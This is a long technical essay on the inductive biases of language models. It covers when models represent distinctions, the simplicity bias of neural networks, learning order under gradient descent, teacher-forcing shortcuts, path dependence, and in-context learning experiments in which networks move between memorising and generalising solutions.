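A language model's picture of the world contains a great many distinctions, and the same trade applies to each. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, derives a condition for when a model should represent the difference between two states of the world, A and B, instead of treating them as the same. It assumes a learner that minimises its loss plus β times the amount of information its representation carries about the world, where β sets how strong the pressure towards simplicity is. Separating A from B is worthwhile when

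average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities in A and in B > β × h

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is how much a predictor lowers its loss by distinguishing the two states, and the average is over the contexts in the training text. The entropy of the distinction, h, is 0.693 nats if A and B are equally likely, and less otherwise.

Suppose a character called Sam is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and this affects only one token in a hundred, where the text has either "he" or "she". Knowing Sam's sex reduces the loss by 0.693 nats on that token and by nothing on the others, an average of 0.00693 nats per token. Recording Sam's sex also takes 0.693 nats, so the model should keep track of it if β is below 0.00693/0.693, or 0.01. In general, a distinction is worth keeping if the average next token reveals more than a fraction β of it.

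When β is zero, any reduction in loss outweighs simplicity. Dalla Riva proves that a representation allows the lowest possible loss only if it distinguishes all states that lead to different next-token probabilities somewhere in the training text. The simplest such representation makes only those distinctions, so it leaves out any difference that the text never reflects, however important that difference is to people.

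The condition does not refer to human concepts. A mathematician cares a great deal whether a long proof is valid, but its validity may hardly change the next word, so a learner under this pressure could ignore it. The same learner might keep a fine-grained spelling pattern that no reader notices. It would keep human concepts if they help to predict what people write, and many surely do, since writers use them to decide what to say.

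The condition also penalises rare subjects less than the crossover formula does. Dalla Riva measures complexity by the average information in the representation, so a rare subject adds little to either the complexity or the gain in prediction, and its frequency cancels out. In the description-length version, the rules for a rare subject count at their full length however rarely the model uses them.

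Dalla Riva trained small transformers on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, to see how the training text affects which distinctions a model makes. When the brackets were removed from the training text, the models predicted correctly bracketed code no better than code with shuffled brackets, with a gap in loss of −0.002. The gap rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept its brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did, although no labels marked which code was correct. This supports the claim that training text determines which distinctions are worth making. It provides little evidence about β, and Dalla Riva does not claim that gradient descent minimises the combined cost. A network under pressure might also store a weak distinction in a noisy form that overlaps with others instead of dropping it.

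### Simple functions before any training

Both formulas assume that the learner has some preference for simplicity. Some of the evidence that real networks have one comes from untrained networks. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that a network with randomly set parameters is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) investigated how much this bias matters.

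Mingard and colleagues used networks that took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew random parameters a hundred million times and recorded which function resulted. They measured a function's complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses, which ranges from very well for "always yes" to hardly at all for a list with no pattern.

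Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability that a random network would produce a given function. There are also roughly twice as many functions with each extra bit, so the networks produced functions of all complexities about equally often. By contrast, a learner that picked uniformly at random from all functions would almost always pick a complex one.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference for simple functions by using much larger random weights, in a type of network where this has a strong effect. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but this no longer offset the huge number of complex ones. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the true function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was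 very complex. The networks with the stronger preference typically settled on a function simpler than the true one.

If random networks already favour simple functions, gradient descent may not be needed to find them. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of training without gradients. The crudest was guess and check, which draws random parameters until one setting classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, where such searches are feasible, accuracy on new examples was comparable to that of gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues could produce a bad solution by training a network to fail on particular test examples, but ordinary training did not find such solutions.

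*Neural Redshift* (2024) traces this result to how a network's parameters map to functions. Its experiments reproduced the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a related theorem. Suppose a small network of width w (units per layer) and depth d (number of layers) can compute the true function. A larger network of width W and depth D can reproduce that function with an enormous number of parameter settings, because most of its parameters can vary without much effect on the output. These settings take up far more volume than the ones that fit the training examples but fail elsewhere. So if one picks at random among all the settings that fit n examples, the error on new ones is, with high probability, at most about w × d × W × D / n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The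 bound grows in proportion to W, although the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with W² (about a million for a width of 1,000).

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of network training, guess and check generalises worse as the network gets wider, and in some cases worse than gradient descent. Greater depth improves its generalisation. Guess and check is also infeasible for anything the size of a language model, so the direct evidence comes from small problems.

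All these results concern the function a network computes, which for a language model means its predictions. They help explain why a network learns a simple pattern rather than a complicated one that fits the same training data. But a preference for simple functions doesn't favour a human-like representation over an alien one that gives the same probabilities. Madhow and Wang's theorem bounds the large network's errors without showing that it works internally like the small one. The local learning coefficient, however, can differ between two networks with identical predictions, because it depends on the parameters that produce them.

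### Where real training differs

Unlike a Bayesian learner, gradient descent doesn't consider every possible setting of the parameters, so it might never reach a solution that both formulas favour. We need a separate theory to explain what it learns first and whether it then moves to a different solution.

The Bayesian calculation is still a good guide for some networks. An earlier version of the paper by Mingard and colleagues, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports that for the seven-input problem the calculation closely predicted how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be. In a doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mingard argues that training approximates Bayesian inference in very wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn features, that is, when their internal representations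 change substantially to suit the task. This limits how far the formulas can help here, because they would need to explain how networks learn representations.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying the Bayesian formula to gradient descent is an analogy. The formula always favours the better predictor in the end, but some of the small transformers they trained kept a simpler, slightly worse solution to the end of training. They suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity, needed more training or lost the ability to change, or that gradient descent may follow a different rule.

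Capacity probably matters a great deal in language models. Over ten trillion tokens, an advantage of 0.001 nats per token would justify about 14 billion extra bits of description. A network with a billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits. Under the formula, this small gain would therefore justify adding almost a whole extra network, but a real network has a fixed size.

Once a network is full, a new representation has to displace something else. Losing what it displaces increases the loss, and training on more text does not remove that increase. A representation that lowers loss by 0.002 nats per token will displace one that lowers it by 0.001 and takes up the same space, however long training lasts. This gives simple representations an advantage that the crossover formula misses, because a compact representation leaves room for others. It helps human concepts only if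 they reduce loss more for the space they occupy than the alternatives do.

Description length also ignores how long a model takes to run. The quantum-field predictor from the LessWrong thread is an extreme case. The laws of quantum field theory fit on a few pages, so they would add little to the length of the message, but nobody could run the calculation. A transformer carries out a limited number of steps for each token, so it can't use a rule that needs many more, however short the rule is, and may have to rely on a long list of approximations instead.

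People also have to predict with limited computation, and some of their concepts may be good approximations for a network too. But the limits differ, since no reader can compare thousands of earlier words at once as a transformer can, and a person can spend an hour thinking about a single word. Dalla Riva suggests there may be a separate pressure towards representations that are easy to use within the available computation, but leaves open how it would combine with the pressure towards representations that carry little information.

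## What gradient descent learns first, and whether it moves on: the theory

Gradient descent takes small steps, each of which lowers the loss immediately, so it has no slope to follow towards a representation that would predict very well once complete but doesn't improve predictions when half built. What a network learns first therefore depends on how steeply the loss falls towards each possible improvement from the network's current weights.

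### Strong patterns come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives the order of learning in deep linear networks. Each unit in these networks outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so several layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't. But several layers learn very differently from one, and the equations for their learning have exact solutions. The networks received an item, such as a canary, and had to output its properties, such as "can fly". Training minimised squared error rather than next-token loss.

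Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns. One pattern might link animals to moving and plants to having roots. Each pattern has a strength, s, which measures how much of the data it accounts for.

With two layers of weights, a pattern has to pass through both. In the simplest case it needs one weight in each layer, u and v, and the strength learned so far is a = uv. The error is ½(s − uv)². The slope for u is proportional to v, and the slope for v is proportional to u, so while both are close to zero neither grows much. If they start out equal, the learned strength follows

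rate of change of a = (2/τ) × a × (s − a)

where τ is a constant that is larger when the training steps are smaller. The result is an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, then a rapid rise, then a levelling off at s. The time it takes to get from a small starting value ε to within ε of the full strength is

t ≈ (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

Apart from the logarithm, this is proportional to 1/s. With τ = 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and ε = 0.001, the times are roughly as follows.

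| Strength s | Squared error the pattern removes (½s²) | Epochs with two layers | Epochs with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 380 | 760 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1,240 | 620 |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 15,000 | 300 |

The pattern with strength 2 goes from 10% to 90% of its full strength between about epochs 135 and 245. The pattern with strength 0.5 is still below 10% at epoch 400 and passes 90% around epoch 840. A single layer does not learn stronger patterns first. All its patterns are at the same percentage of their full strength at any moment, and the weak ones finish slightly earlier because they have less strength to gain.

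The pattern in the last row is the closest example here of a slight improvement in prediction. Learning it removes one ten-thousandth as much error as learning the first pattern, and it has reached only about 8% of its full strength when the second pattern is complete. The two-layer network can still learn it eventually, but if a developer stopped training at that point, the model would mostly lack it.

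### Animals before birds

Suppose that canaries, salmon, oaks and roses all grow, that the two animals move and the two plants have roots, and that each has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark and petals). The split between animals and plants is then about 1.7 times as strong as the split between birds and fish, so the network learns it first. Saxe and colleagues prove that the network learns broader distinctions first when the data form a hierarchy like a family tree, because those distinctions affect more items and properties. Children also tend to separate animals from plants before they separate birds from fish.

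During training, the network even makes a childlike mistake. Once it has learned what all four have in common and how animals differ from plants, but not yet how canaries differ from salmon, it gives both animals a score of 0.5 for flying, halfway between no and yes. The salmon's score falls to zero when the network learns the difference between birds and fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children believing that worms have bones, even though they have never seen a worm with bones.

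The likeness isn't complete. In naming tasks, usually given to older children and adults, people are quicker with a middle-level name ("bird") than with a broader one ("animal") or a narrower one ("robin"). The theory can reproduce this only if items in different middle-level categories are especially unlike each other.

This likeness depends partly on gradient descent. In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe trained small linear networks on eight items and fifteen properties using many different learning rules. Most of the rules reached zero training error. Only networks trained with rules near gradient descent learned the broad categories clearly before the narrow ones and made temporary mistakes like the one about salmon. Under rules that strongly reinforced connections between units active at the same time, the internal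 representations did not reflect the hierarchy at all. Networks with the same training error could therefore have very different internal representations, depending on the learning rule.

The size of the starting weights also matters. When the weights start small, items with similar properties end up with similar internal activity. A network with larger starting weights can make the same predictions with internal activity that distorts those similarities almost arbitrarily.

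Saxe and colleagues also give a condition for a network to learn a category from noisy data. In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, where a category's typical properties each occur in 60% of its members and 20% of other items, the network can learn the category if the number of members multiplied by the number of typical properties exceeds about 1,265. A category with 40 members and 40 typical properties meets this condition, but one with 30 of each doesn't. This gives some mathematical support to the idea that learners share concepts because of the structure of the world. "Dog", unlike "red things that can't swim", groups many things that have many properties in common. But the condition depends on how often properties occur in the data, so a spelling or web formatting pattern could meet it as easily as "dog" does.

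### How early learning can slow later learning

In the deep linear network, learning a strong pattern doesn't hold back a weak one, because each pattern has its own equation that doesn't include the others. This separation relies on squared error, uncorrelated inputs and tiny starting weights.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights, changes the outcome. If the penalty in the example with u and v is (μ/2)(u² + v²), the learned strength settles at s − μ, or at zero when s is smaller than μ. With μ = 0.05, the network learns the pattern of strength 0.5 to a strength of 0.45 and never learns the pattern of strength 0.02, however long training lasts. A preference for small weights can therefore permanently exclude a slightly better predictor.

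The loss that language models use also causes one learned pattern to slow the learning of others. For a choice between two words, each example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the right word. Once one cue has raised p, the example does less to teach the model every other cue for the same word. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect, which they call gradient starvation.

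In "the keys to the cabinet are", the subject ("keys") determines whether the verb is "is" or "are", but the nearest noun ("cabinet") is easier to find. Before the model has learned anything, p is 0.5, and the average push towards using the subject is also 0.5. If the two nouns agree in number 95% of the time, the average push falls to 0.095, about a fifth as much, once the model relies on the nearest noun with the right degree of confidence. If they agreed 99.9% of the time, it would fall to 0.002, 1/250 of its original size, and switching to the subject would save only about 0.008 nats per verb.

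So in this example starvation hardly affects a cue that would still improve predictions a lot. It mostly affects cues that would improve them only marginally, and a cue that would add nothing gets no push. Most language models are trained with optimisers that partly compensate for starvation by taking larger steps for parameters whose slopes are consistently small. The sums above assume that the model can already identify the subject. A real network has to learn to do this, and if a partly learned version of the ability doesn't help predict the verb, the slope towards it may be close to zero even when the full ability would improve predictions a lot.

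### The path-finding failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task in which networks miss a large gain. Developers normally train language models by teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token of an answer from an input that includes the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Those correct tokens can give the model a shortcut.

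The task is to find a path through a graph shaped like a star, in which several arms lead out from a central point. A small example has the arms

7 → 12 → 40 → 88 and 7 → 31 → 5 → 63

The model receives the individual links in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (63). It has to output 7, 31, 5, 63. An easy method is to follow the links backwards from the goal, from 63 to 5 to 31 to 7, then write the result in reverse. A person would probably spot this quickly.

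During training, though, the model is given "7, 31" when it has to predict the third number, so it can find the link that starts with 31 and copy the number at the other end. This shortcut works for every step after the first. It fails on the first step because 7 has links to both 12 and 31, and the right choice depends on the goal.

Once the network has learned the shortcut, the later numbers no longer push it towards the backward method. Only the first step does, and partial progress on it doesn't lower the loss. If the network gets one of five backward steps wrong, it ends up somewhere arbitrary in the graph and its answer is no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially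 with the length of the path.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a small Mamba model (a different kind of network) from scratch on the task, and fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Large on it. Each model trained on up to 200,000 graphs and fitted the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did about as well as guessing an arm at random, which gives 50% accuracy with two arms and 20% with five. To check for the shortcut, they gave the models a randomly chosen first step. The models then followed that arm to its end almost every time, even when it led away from the goal.

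When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the models had to write the path from goal to start, even the networks trained from scratch solved the task. The networks could therefore represent and learn the backward method, but ordinary training didn't lead them to it. In another experiment, they hid the correct earlier tokens during training. This usually made the task too hard to learn, but on some easier graphs the models learned it and solved new graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats the teacher-forcing explanation as a hypothesis, and counts this mixed result as further evidence for it.

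With two arms, guessing the first step gives a loss of 0.693 nats on that token, about 60 times the 0.011-nat gain that counted as "marginally better" in the "Paris" example. The method the networks missed was short to describe and easy for a person to see, so a preference for simple programs or for human ways of thinking would have led to it. Gradient descent instead favoured what it could learn in steps that were each useful on their own.

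It is unclear how often ordinary text contains traps like this. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest stories in which a conflict comes first and the backstory that explains it comes later. A model might learn to write the ending from both without learning to plan the backstory in advance. They don't test this conjecture. In ordinary text, unlike in the star graphs, partial understanding usually helps a little. A reader who half understands a plot can guess the next scene better than one who doesn't understand it at all.

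### Longer reasoning that is easier to learn

The path-finding problem would be easier if the training answers included the intermediate steps. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, studied which kind of intermediate steps a network learns most easily. They trained a transformer with 28.5 million parameters on questions, written reasoning and answers, where each question asked for the route with the lowest total weight through a graph with up to seven layers of points.

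The efficient reasoning worked through the graph layer by layer and took about 33 steps on average. The inefficient reasoning followed one route as far as possible before going back to try others, and took about 58. Both always led to a correct answer. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on the inefficient reasoning solved more new graphs, despite having about a third fewer examples. With the same number of examples, about 200,000, their lead was larger. Models trained without any reasoning failed to generalise to the larger graphs.

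Length alone didn't help. Reasoning that explored the graph in random order took about 43 steps and gave the worst results of the three. Repeating steps of the efficient reasoning didn't help either, and sometimes hurt. Alberghi and colleagues found that models trained on the longer reasoning were more confident of each next token, while those trained on the random order were less confident. They think each step of the longer reasoning follows more predictably from the steps just before it, which makes it easier to learn.

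Each model was trained on only one of the two methods, so the experiment did not test which one a model would favour if trained on both. It shows that the most efficient procedure can be harder to learn than a longer one whose individual steps are predictable. Human text may help a model in the same way when people write out their reasoning in small steps. Alberghi and colleagues remark that a person reading one of their graphs would also go back and try again, but they did not test people.

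### When the loss no longer decides

Theorists have also studied which solution gradient descent favours when several have equal loss. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, Christos Thrampoulidis analysed a model with fixed internal vectors for contexts, so training changes only the weights that turn those vectors into scores for tokens. Suppose that after "she drank her" the training text has "tea" twice as often as "coffee", and never has "sand". If the model is flexible enough, gradient descent brings the difference between the scores for "tea" and "coffee" to ln 2, which gives the right two-to-one ratio, and keeps lowering the score for "sand" without limit. Many directions of change in the weights would do this, and gradient descent settles into the one that separates tokens that occur from those that don't by the widest margin for a given size of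 weights.

The theorem can't say whether this solution uses human concepts, because the representation of each context is fixed in advance.

Liu, Xie and colleagues also studied models that learn their representations. They trace the continued improvement on other tasks to the noise in gradient descent, which comes from using a small random batch of text at each step. They prove that this noise favours flatter solutions. In their experiments, among models with the same loss, flatter solutions also tended to do better on the other tasks. Singular learning theory also predicts a preference for flat solutions, but the preference Liu and colleagues describe comes from how the parameters move during training.

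The LessWrong post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* claims nearly the opposite, that nothing interesting ever happens when training moves among solutions that all have the minimum loss. Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against this, but they come from models trained almost to the minimum loss. Developers of large language models stop training well before that, so the slope of the loss probably influences these models far more than the drift towards flatness does.

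Kaplan points out that finished models with the same pretraining loss can also differ greatly in ability because of later reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan puts GPT-4o and o1 at a loss of about 0.904 and o3 at 0.902, with scores on Anthropic's capability index of 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

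These figures show that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes finished models capable. They are weak evidence about which representations pretraining favours, because the gap between GPT-4o and o3 may come almost entirely from what developers did after pretraining. OpenAI accepts that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, but still expects small reductions in loss to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach the entropy of the text.

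### High and low path dependence

Whether an early representation survives depends on more than the order of learning. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as how sensitive a model's final behaviour is to the details of training. They describe the two extremes of path dependence in terms of circuits, which are groups of connected units that do one job.

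If training were maximally path dependent, the circuits a network learns early would differ from run to run and strongly affect the final model. Later training would never delete them, and they would keep handling the parts of the task they solved early. Examining a model halfway through training would then reveal a lot about the finished one. Comparing how simple the possible final models are would not be enough to predict the result, because the order in which circuits formed would matter.

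If path dependence is minimal, different training runs end up with much the same model, whatever they learned first. Training often replaces clumsy early circuits with better ones, sometimes very late. In grokking, for example, a network that has memorised its training examples later switches to a general rule. A formula that weighs complexity against loss would be a much better guide to the final model here, since the route to it would hardly matter.

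The two extremes combine separate questions, including whether a model halfway through training resembles the finished model and whether two runs resemble each other. Hebbar and Hubinger are unsure whether the answers go together. Both can be true of the deep linear network. It keeps every pattern it learns, which sounds like high path dependence, but from small starting weights every run learns the same patterns in the same order, as it would under low path dependence. So similar results from separate runs of a language model would not show that training had discarded the early representations.

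Networks that behave similarly can also have different parameters. Simon-Pepin Lehalleur, responding to the LessWrong post on learning theory, read it as describing a lot of path dependence in the weights but very little in the function the network computes. An intermediate possibility, relevant to anyone looking for human concepts inside a model, is that two networks compute nearly the same function using different representations.

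If human concepts are among the first things a model learns, as the machine-learning engineer on LessWrong expected, high path dependence would help them last. It would equally preserve an early shortcut that no person would use. Low path dependence need not favour alien concepts, because every run might arrive at human ones. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth, and accept a commenter's point that the answer probably varies between training procedures.

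### Does gradient descent reach the lowest loss?

In some special cases, gradient descent provably finds the model with the lowest loss. A deep linear network with small random starting weights and no weight decay learns every pattern at its full strength. If Thrampoulidis's linear model is flexible enough, its loss approaches the entropy of the training text, although reaching it would require infinite weights. Networks with far more parameters than they need can also often get their *training* loss close to its minimum, but they may do so by memorising, as the path-finding networks did.

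The claim is false in general, and the path-finding networks are a clear counterexample. They still did no better than chance at choosing the first step on new graphs, although the same kinds of network could learn a method that solves the task.

The LessWrong post explains such failures by describing two craters whose floors look identical. A valley leads down into one, while the other stands alone on a plain. Gradient descent can reach the first from far away because each step along the valley lowers the loss, but it reaches the second only if it happens to start very close by. If a circuit needs ten parameters, each in the right tenth of its range, and nothing improves until all ten are right, a random starting point will work about once in ten billion attempts. If each parameter helps on its own, gradient descent can set them one after another. Even if both circuits had the same description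 length and local learning coefficient, training would almost always produce the one that can be built a parameter at a time.

Repeated runs often end with nearly the same loss, and the post explains how this could happen even if none of them has reached the minimum. Suppose a network could learn 10,000 small circuits of equal value, and each run learns any given one with a probability of 70%. Almost every run will then learn between 6,900 and 7,100 of them. The losses will be very close, even though each run has missed a different set of about 3,000 circuits.

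Developers stop training large language models while the loss is still falling, so the models do not reach even a local minimum. A model may therefore lack a slightly better representation either because no gradual path leads to it or because training ended before gradient descent reached it.

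## Experiments in which the simpler solution predicts slightly worse

The path-finding networks missed a solution that was both short to describe and far better at prediction. The crossover formula describes a trade-off in which the simpler solution predicts worse. Testing that trade-off directly requires tasks where researchers know both the simple solution and the one with the lowest loss. They have found several by studying in-context learning, which is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The experiments use small transformers and artificial data, and they test simplicity rather than human concepts.

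### Two ways to fit a line

In-context linear regression trains a network on tasks, each of which is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Before training, the researchers draw M tasks at random from a normal distribution, where M is called the task diversity. Each training sequence uses one of these tasks and contains 16 examples. An example has eight random inputs and an answer, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the matching number in w, plus random noise. The network has to predict each answer from its inputs and the examples before it.

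Training minimises the average squared error, which is closely related to the next-token loss. A model that spreads its probability in a bell curve with variance σ² around its prediction has a loss of (squared error)/(2σ²) nats, plus a constant.

There are two natural ways to estimate w from the examples so far:

- **The generalising predictor** is ridge regression, which estimates w as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy. Here X holds the inputs, y the answers, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is ordinary line fitting with a slight pull towards zero, and it is the best method if w could be anything in the normal distribution.
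- **The memorising predictor** considers only the M training tasks. It weights each one by exp(−S/(2σ²)), where S is the task's total squared error on the examples so far, and takes the weighted average.

In a simplified version, each task is a single number, a slope, and the noise has variance 0.25. The only slopes in training are −1 and 2, and the prompt has one example, with input 1 and answer 1.5. Ridge estimates the slope as 1.5/1.25, or 1.2. The memorising predictor gives 2 about 160,000 times as much weight as −1, so its estimate is 2.0. That is almost certainly right during training, because no other slopes occur. But on a new task with a slope of 0.7, ridge's estimate would approach 0.7 as examples were added, while the memorising predictor would settle on 2, the nearer of the two training slopes.

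For any finite M, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average over all possible tasks, weighted by their probability given the examples, and in training only the M tasks are possible. Any other predictor has an extra loss equal to its average squared distance from that best prediction. As M grows, the average over the training tasks approaches the average over the whole normal distribution, which is ridge's prediction, so the gap between ridge and the memorising predictor shrinks towards zero.

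When M is small, ridge predicts much worse than the memorising predictor. Four examples leave four of the eight directions in w undetermined, so ridge has an average squared error of at least 4 on top of the noise. If there are only a few hundred training tasks, four examples are usually enough for the memorising predictor to identify the right task, and its error is then much smaller.

Ridge is the same short rule for any number of training tasks, M. The memorising predictor needs eight numbers for each task, so 1,024 for 128 tasks and 262,144 for 32,768. With very few tasks, though, the memorising predictor can be simpler than ridge as well as more accurate. When M is 1, for example, it applies one fixed w.

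### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer transformer on about 128 million sequences, varying the number of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorising predictor's loss and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor would have.

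They then gave the network more sequences for each task, by using larger batches or training for twice as long. According to the crossover formula, this should favour memorising. It did when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, the extra data brought the network closer to ridge, even though another predictor had a lower training loss.

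Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks above the threshold would start memorising if trained for longer. They used a smaller, four-layer network, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Training it for four times as long, up to two million steps, did not move the threshold. With up to 1,024 tasks, the network came closest to ridge and then turned towards memorising at a step that grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed the turn by nearly 40%. With more than 1,024 tasks, the networks kept approaching ridge until training ended, well past the step at which this pattern predicts a turn.

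Another possibility is that the transformer had only roughly memorised the tasks. To test this, the researchers built a blurred version of the memorising predictor, which also allowed for tasks close to each training task, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better.

Making the small network wider or deeper also raised the threshold, so larger networks memorised at task diversities where a smaller one still used ridge regression. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, but overall performance got worse.

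### Ridge appears, then fades

Carroll and colleagues tracked a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters throughout training. They trained it with different values of M, the number of training tasks, from 1 to 32,768, and once with an unlimited supply of tasks. Every run started from the same random parameters and lasted 150,000 steps, or about 154 million sequences, with no weight decay. Each larger set of tasks included all the smaller ones, so the runs shared at least one task on which their predictions could be compared.

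| Training tasks (M) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |
| unlimited | 150,000 | ridge |

With very few tasks, the network went straight to the memorising predictor. With 16 to 128 tasks, its loss on new tasks fell towards ridge's level and later rose to the memorising predictor's, as the network moved to the solution with the lower training loss. With 362 or more tasks, the network reached ridge and stayed close to it. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended in between, with their loss still falling very slowly.

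These descriptions depend on comparing the networks with two predictors chosen in advance. Carroll and colleagues therefore also applied principal component analysis to the networks' predictions throughout training. This method finds the main directions in which a set of measurements varies. The second-strongest direction separated ridge from the memorising predictor, although the analysis used neither predictor. At intermediate task diversity, the networks' paths bent towards ridge on the way to memorising. Random wandering can also produce bends in plots like these, so the researchers trust the bends only because they coincide with the changes in loss on new tasks.

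They explain the temporary stage by the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free-energy formula. They estimated complexity (λ, the local learning coefficient) by randomly nudging a trained network's parameters and measuring how much the loss rose. Among the networks that ended up memorising, complexity increased with the number of tasks, and it passed the complexity of ridge at about the number where ridge began to appear as a temporary stage. This fits the explanation, because with fewer tasks than that the memorising predictor is both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so the trade-off doesn't favour going through ridge first.

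However, the estimates stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, which may mean that the networks only approximated the memorising predictor. No network above the threshold reached the memorising solution, so its complexity there was not measured.

Taken literally, the formula can't explain the threshold. λ is at most half the number of parameters, or about 1.3 million here, so the complexity penalty after 154 million sequences is at most about 25 million nats. A gain of 0.16 nats per sequence would outweigh it. With 362 tasks, the memorising predictor's advantage over ridge is, by a rough calculation, more than 10 nats per sequence. A Bayesian learner would have switched from ridge very early, but the network still predicted like ridge at the end of training, even though switching would have gained it more than half a nat per prediction.

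A lack of capacity, one of the possible reasons mentioned earlier, seems unlikely because 362 tasks take up only 2,896 numbers. However, the network also has to learn how to use those numbers, and smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds. There is some preliminary support for the idea that the network had lost the ability to change. Near the threshold, it would have had to start moving to memorising at around the time complexity fell in all the networks. Earlier researchers had found that many weights in a similar transformer collapsed to zero during such a fall. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion.

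Their threshold is about a hundredth of the one in the eight-layer network. They used a shallower, wider network, less noisy data and a different learning-rate schedule, and judged the threshold by the networks' final state rather than by the effect of extra data. So the number of tasks at which an easy solution survives depends on more than the data.

### Predicting when the switch happens

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) expressed the tradeoff between loss and complexity as a formula that predicts a network's output at any point in training. They tested it on linear regression and two other tasks.

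In one task, each sequence is a series of draws from one of M urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next colour. The memorising predictor estimates which training urn the balls are coming from. The generalising predictor uses only the colours drawn so far and adds one to each colour's count. With eight colours and three reds in the first ten draws, it gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 22%.

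The other was a classification task, in which the network has to label a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in the sequence. The network can look up the label in the sequence or remember it from training.

In each task, the formula gives the log-odds of memorising over generalising:

log-odds = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The symbols are:

- **N** is the number of training steps.
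- **ΔL** is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss.
- **K_M and K_G** are the description lengths of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers estimated them by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs.
- **α, β and γ** are numbers fitted to the networks' outputs. α makes the evidence grow more slowly as training goes on, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets how much each step counts.

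With α = 0 and β = 1, this has the same form as the description-length trade-off. The log-odds then become a weight between 0 and 1, and the predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs.

The three numbers were enough to predict the networks' outputs very well, including for combinations of training time and task diversity that the researchers had left out of the fit. Across 72 sets of conditions, with different network widths, sequence lengths and task sizes, the predictions explained 97% of the variance in the regression task. They had an average agreement of 0.92 with the networks in the classification task and a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve because the networks mostly behave like one predictor or the other, so the formula only has to pick the right one, but locating the boundary between the two behaviours is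 harder. Wurgaft and colleagues left out parts of the formula in turn and concluded that it needs both the preference for simplicity and the slowing growth of evidence.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

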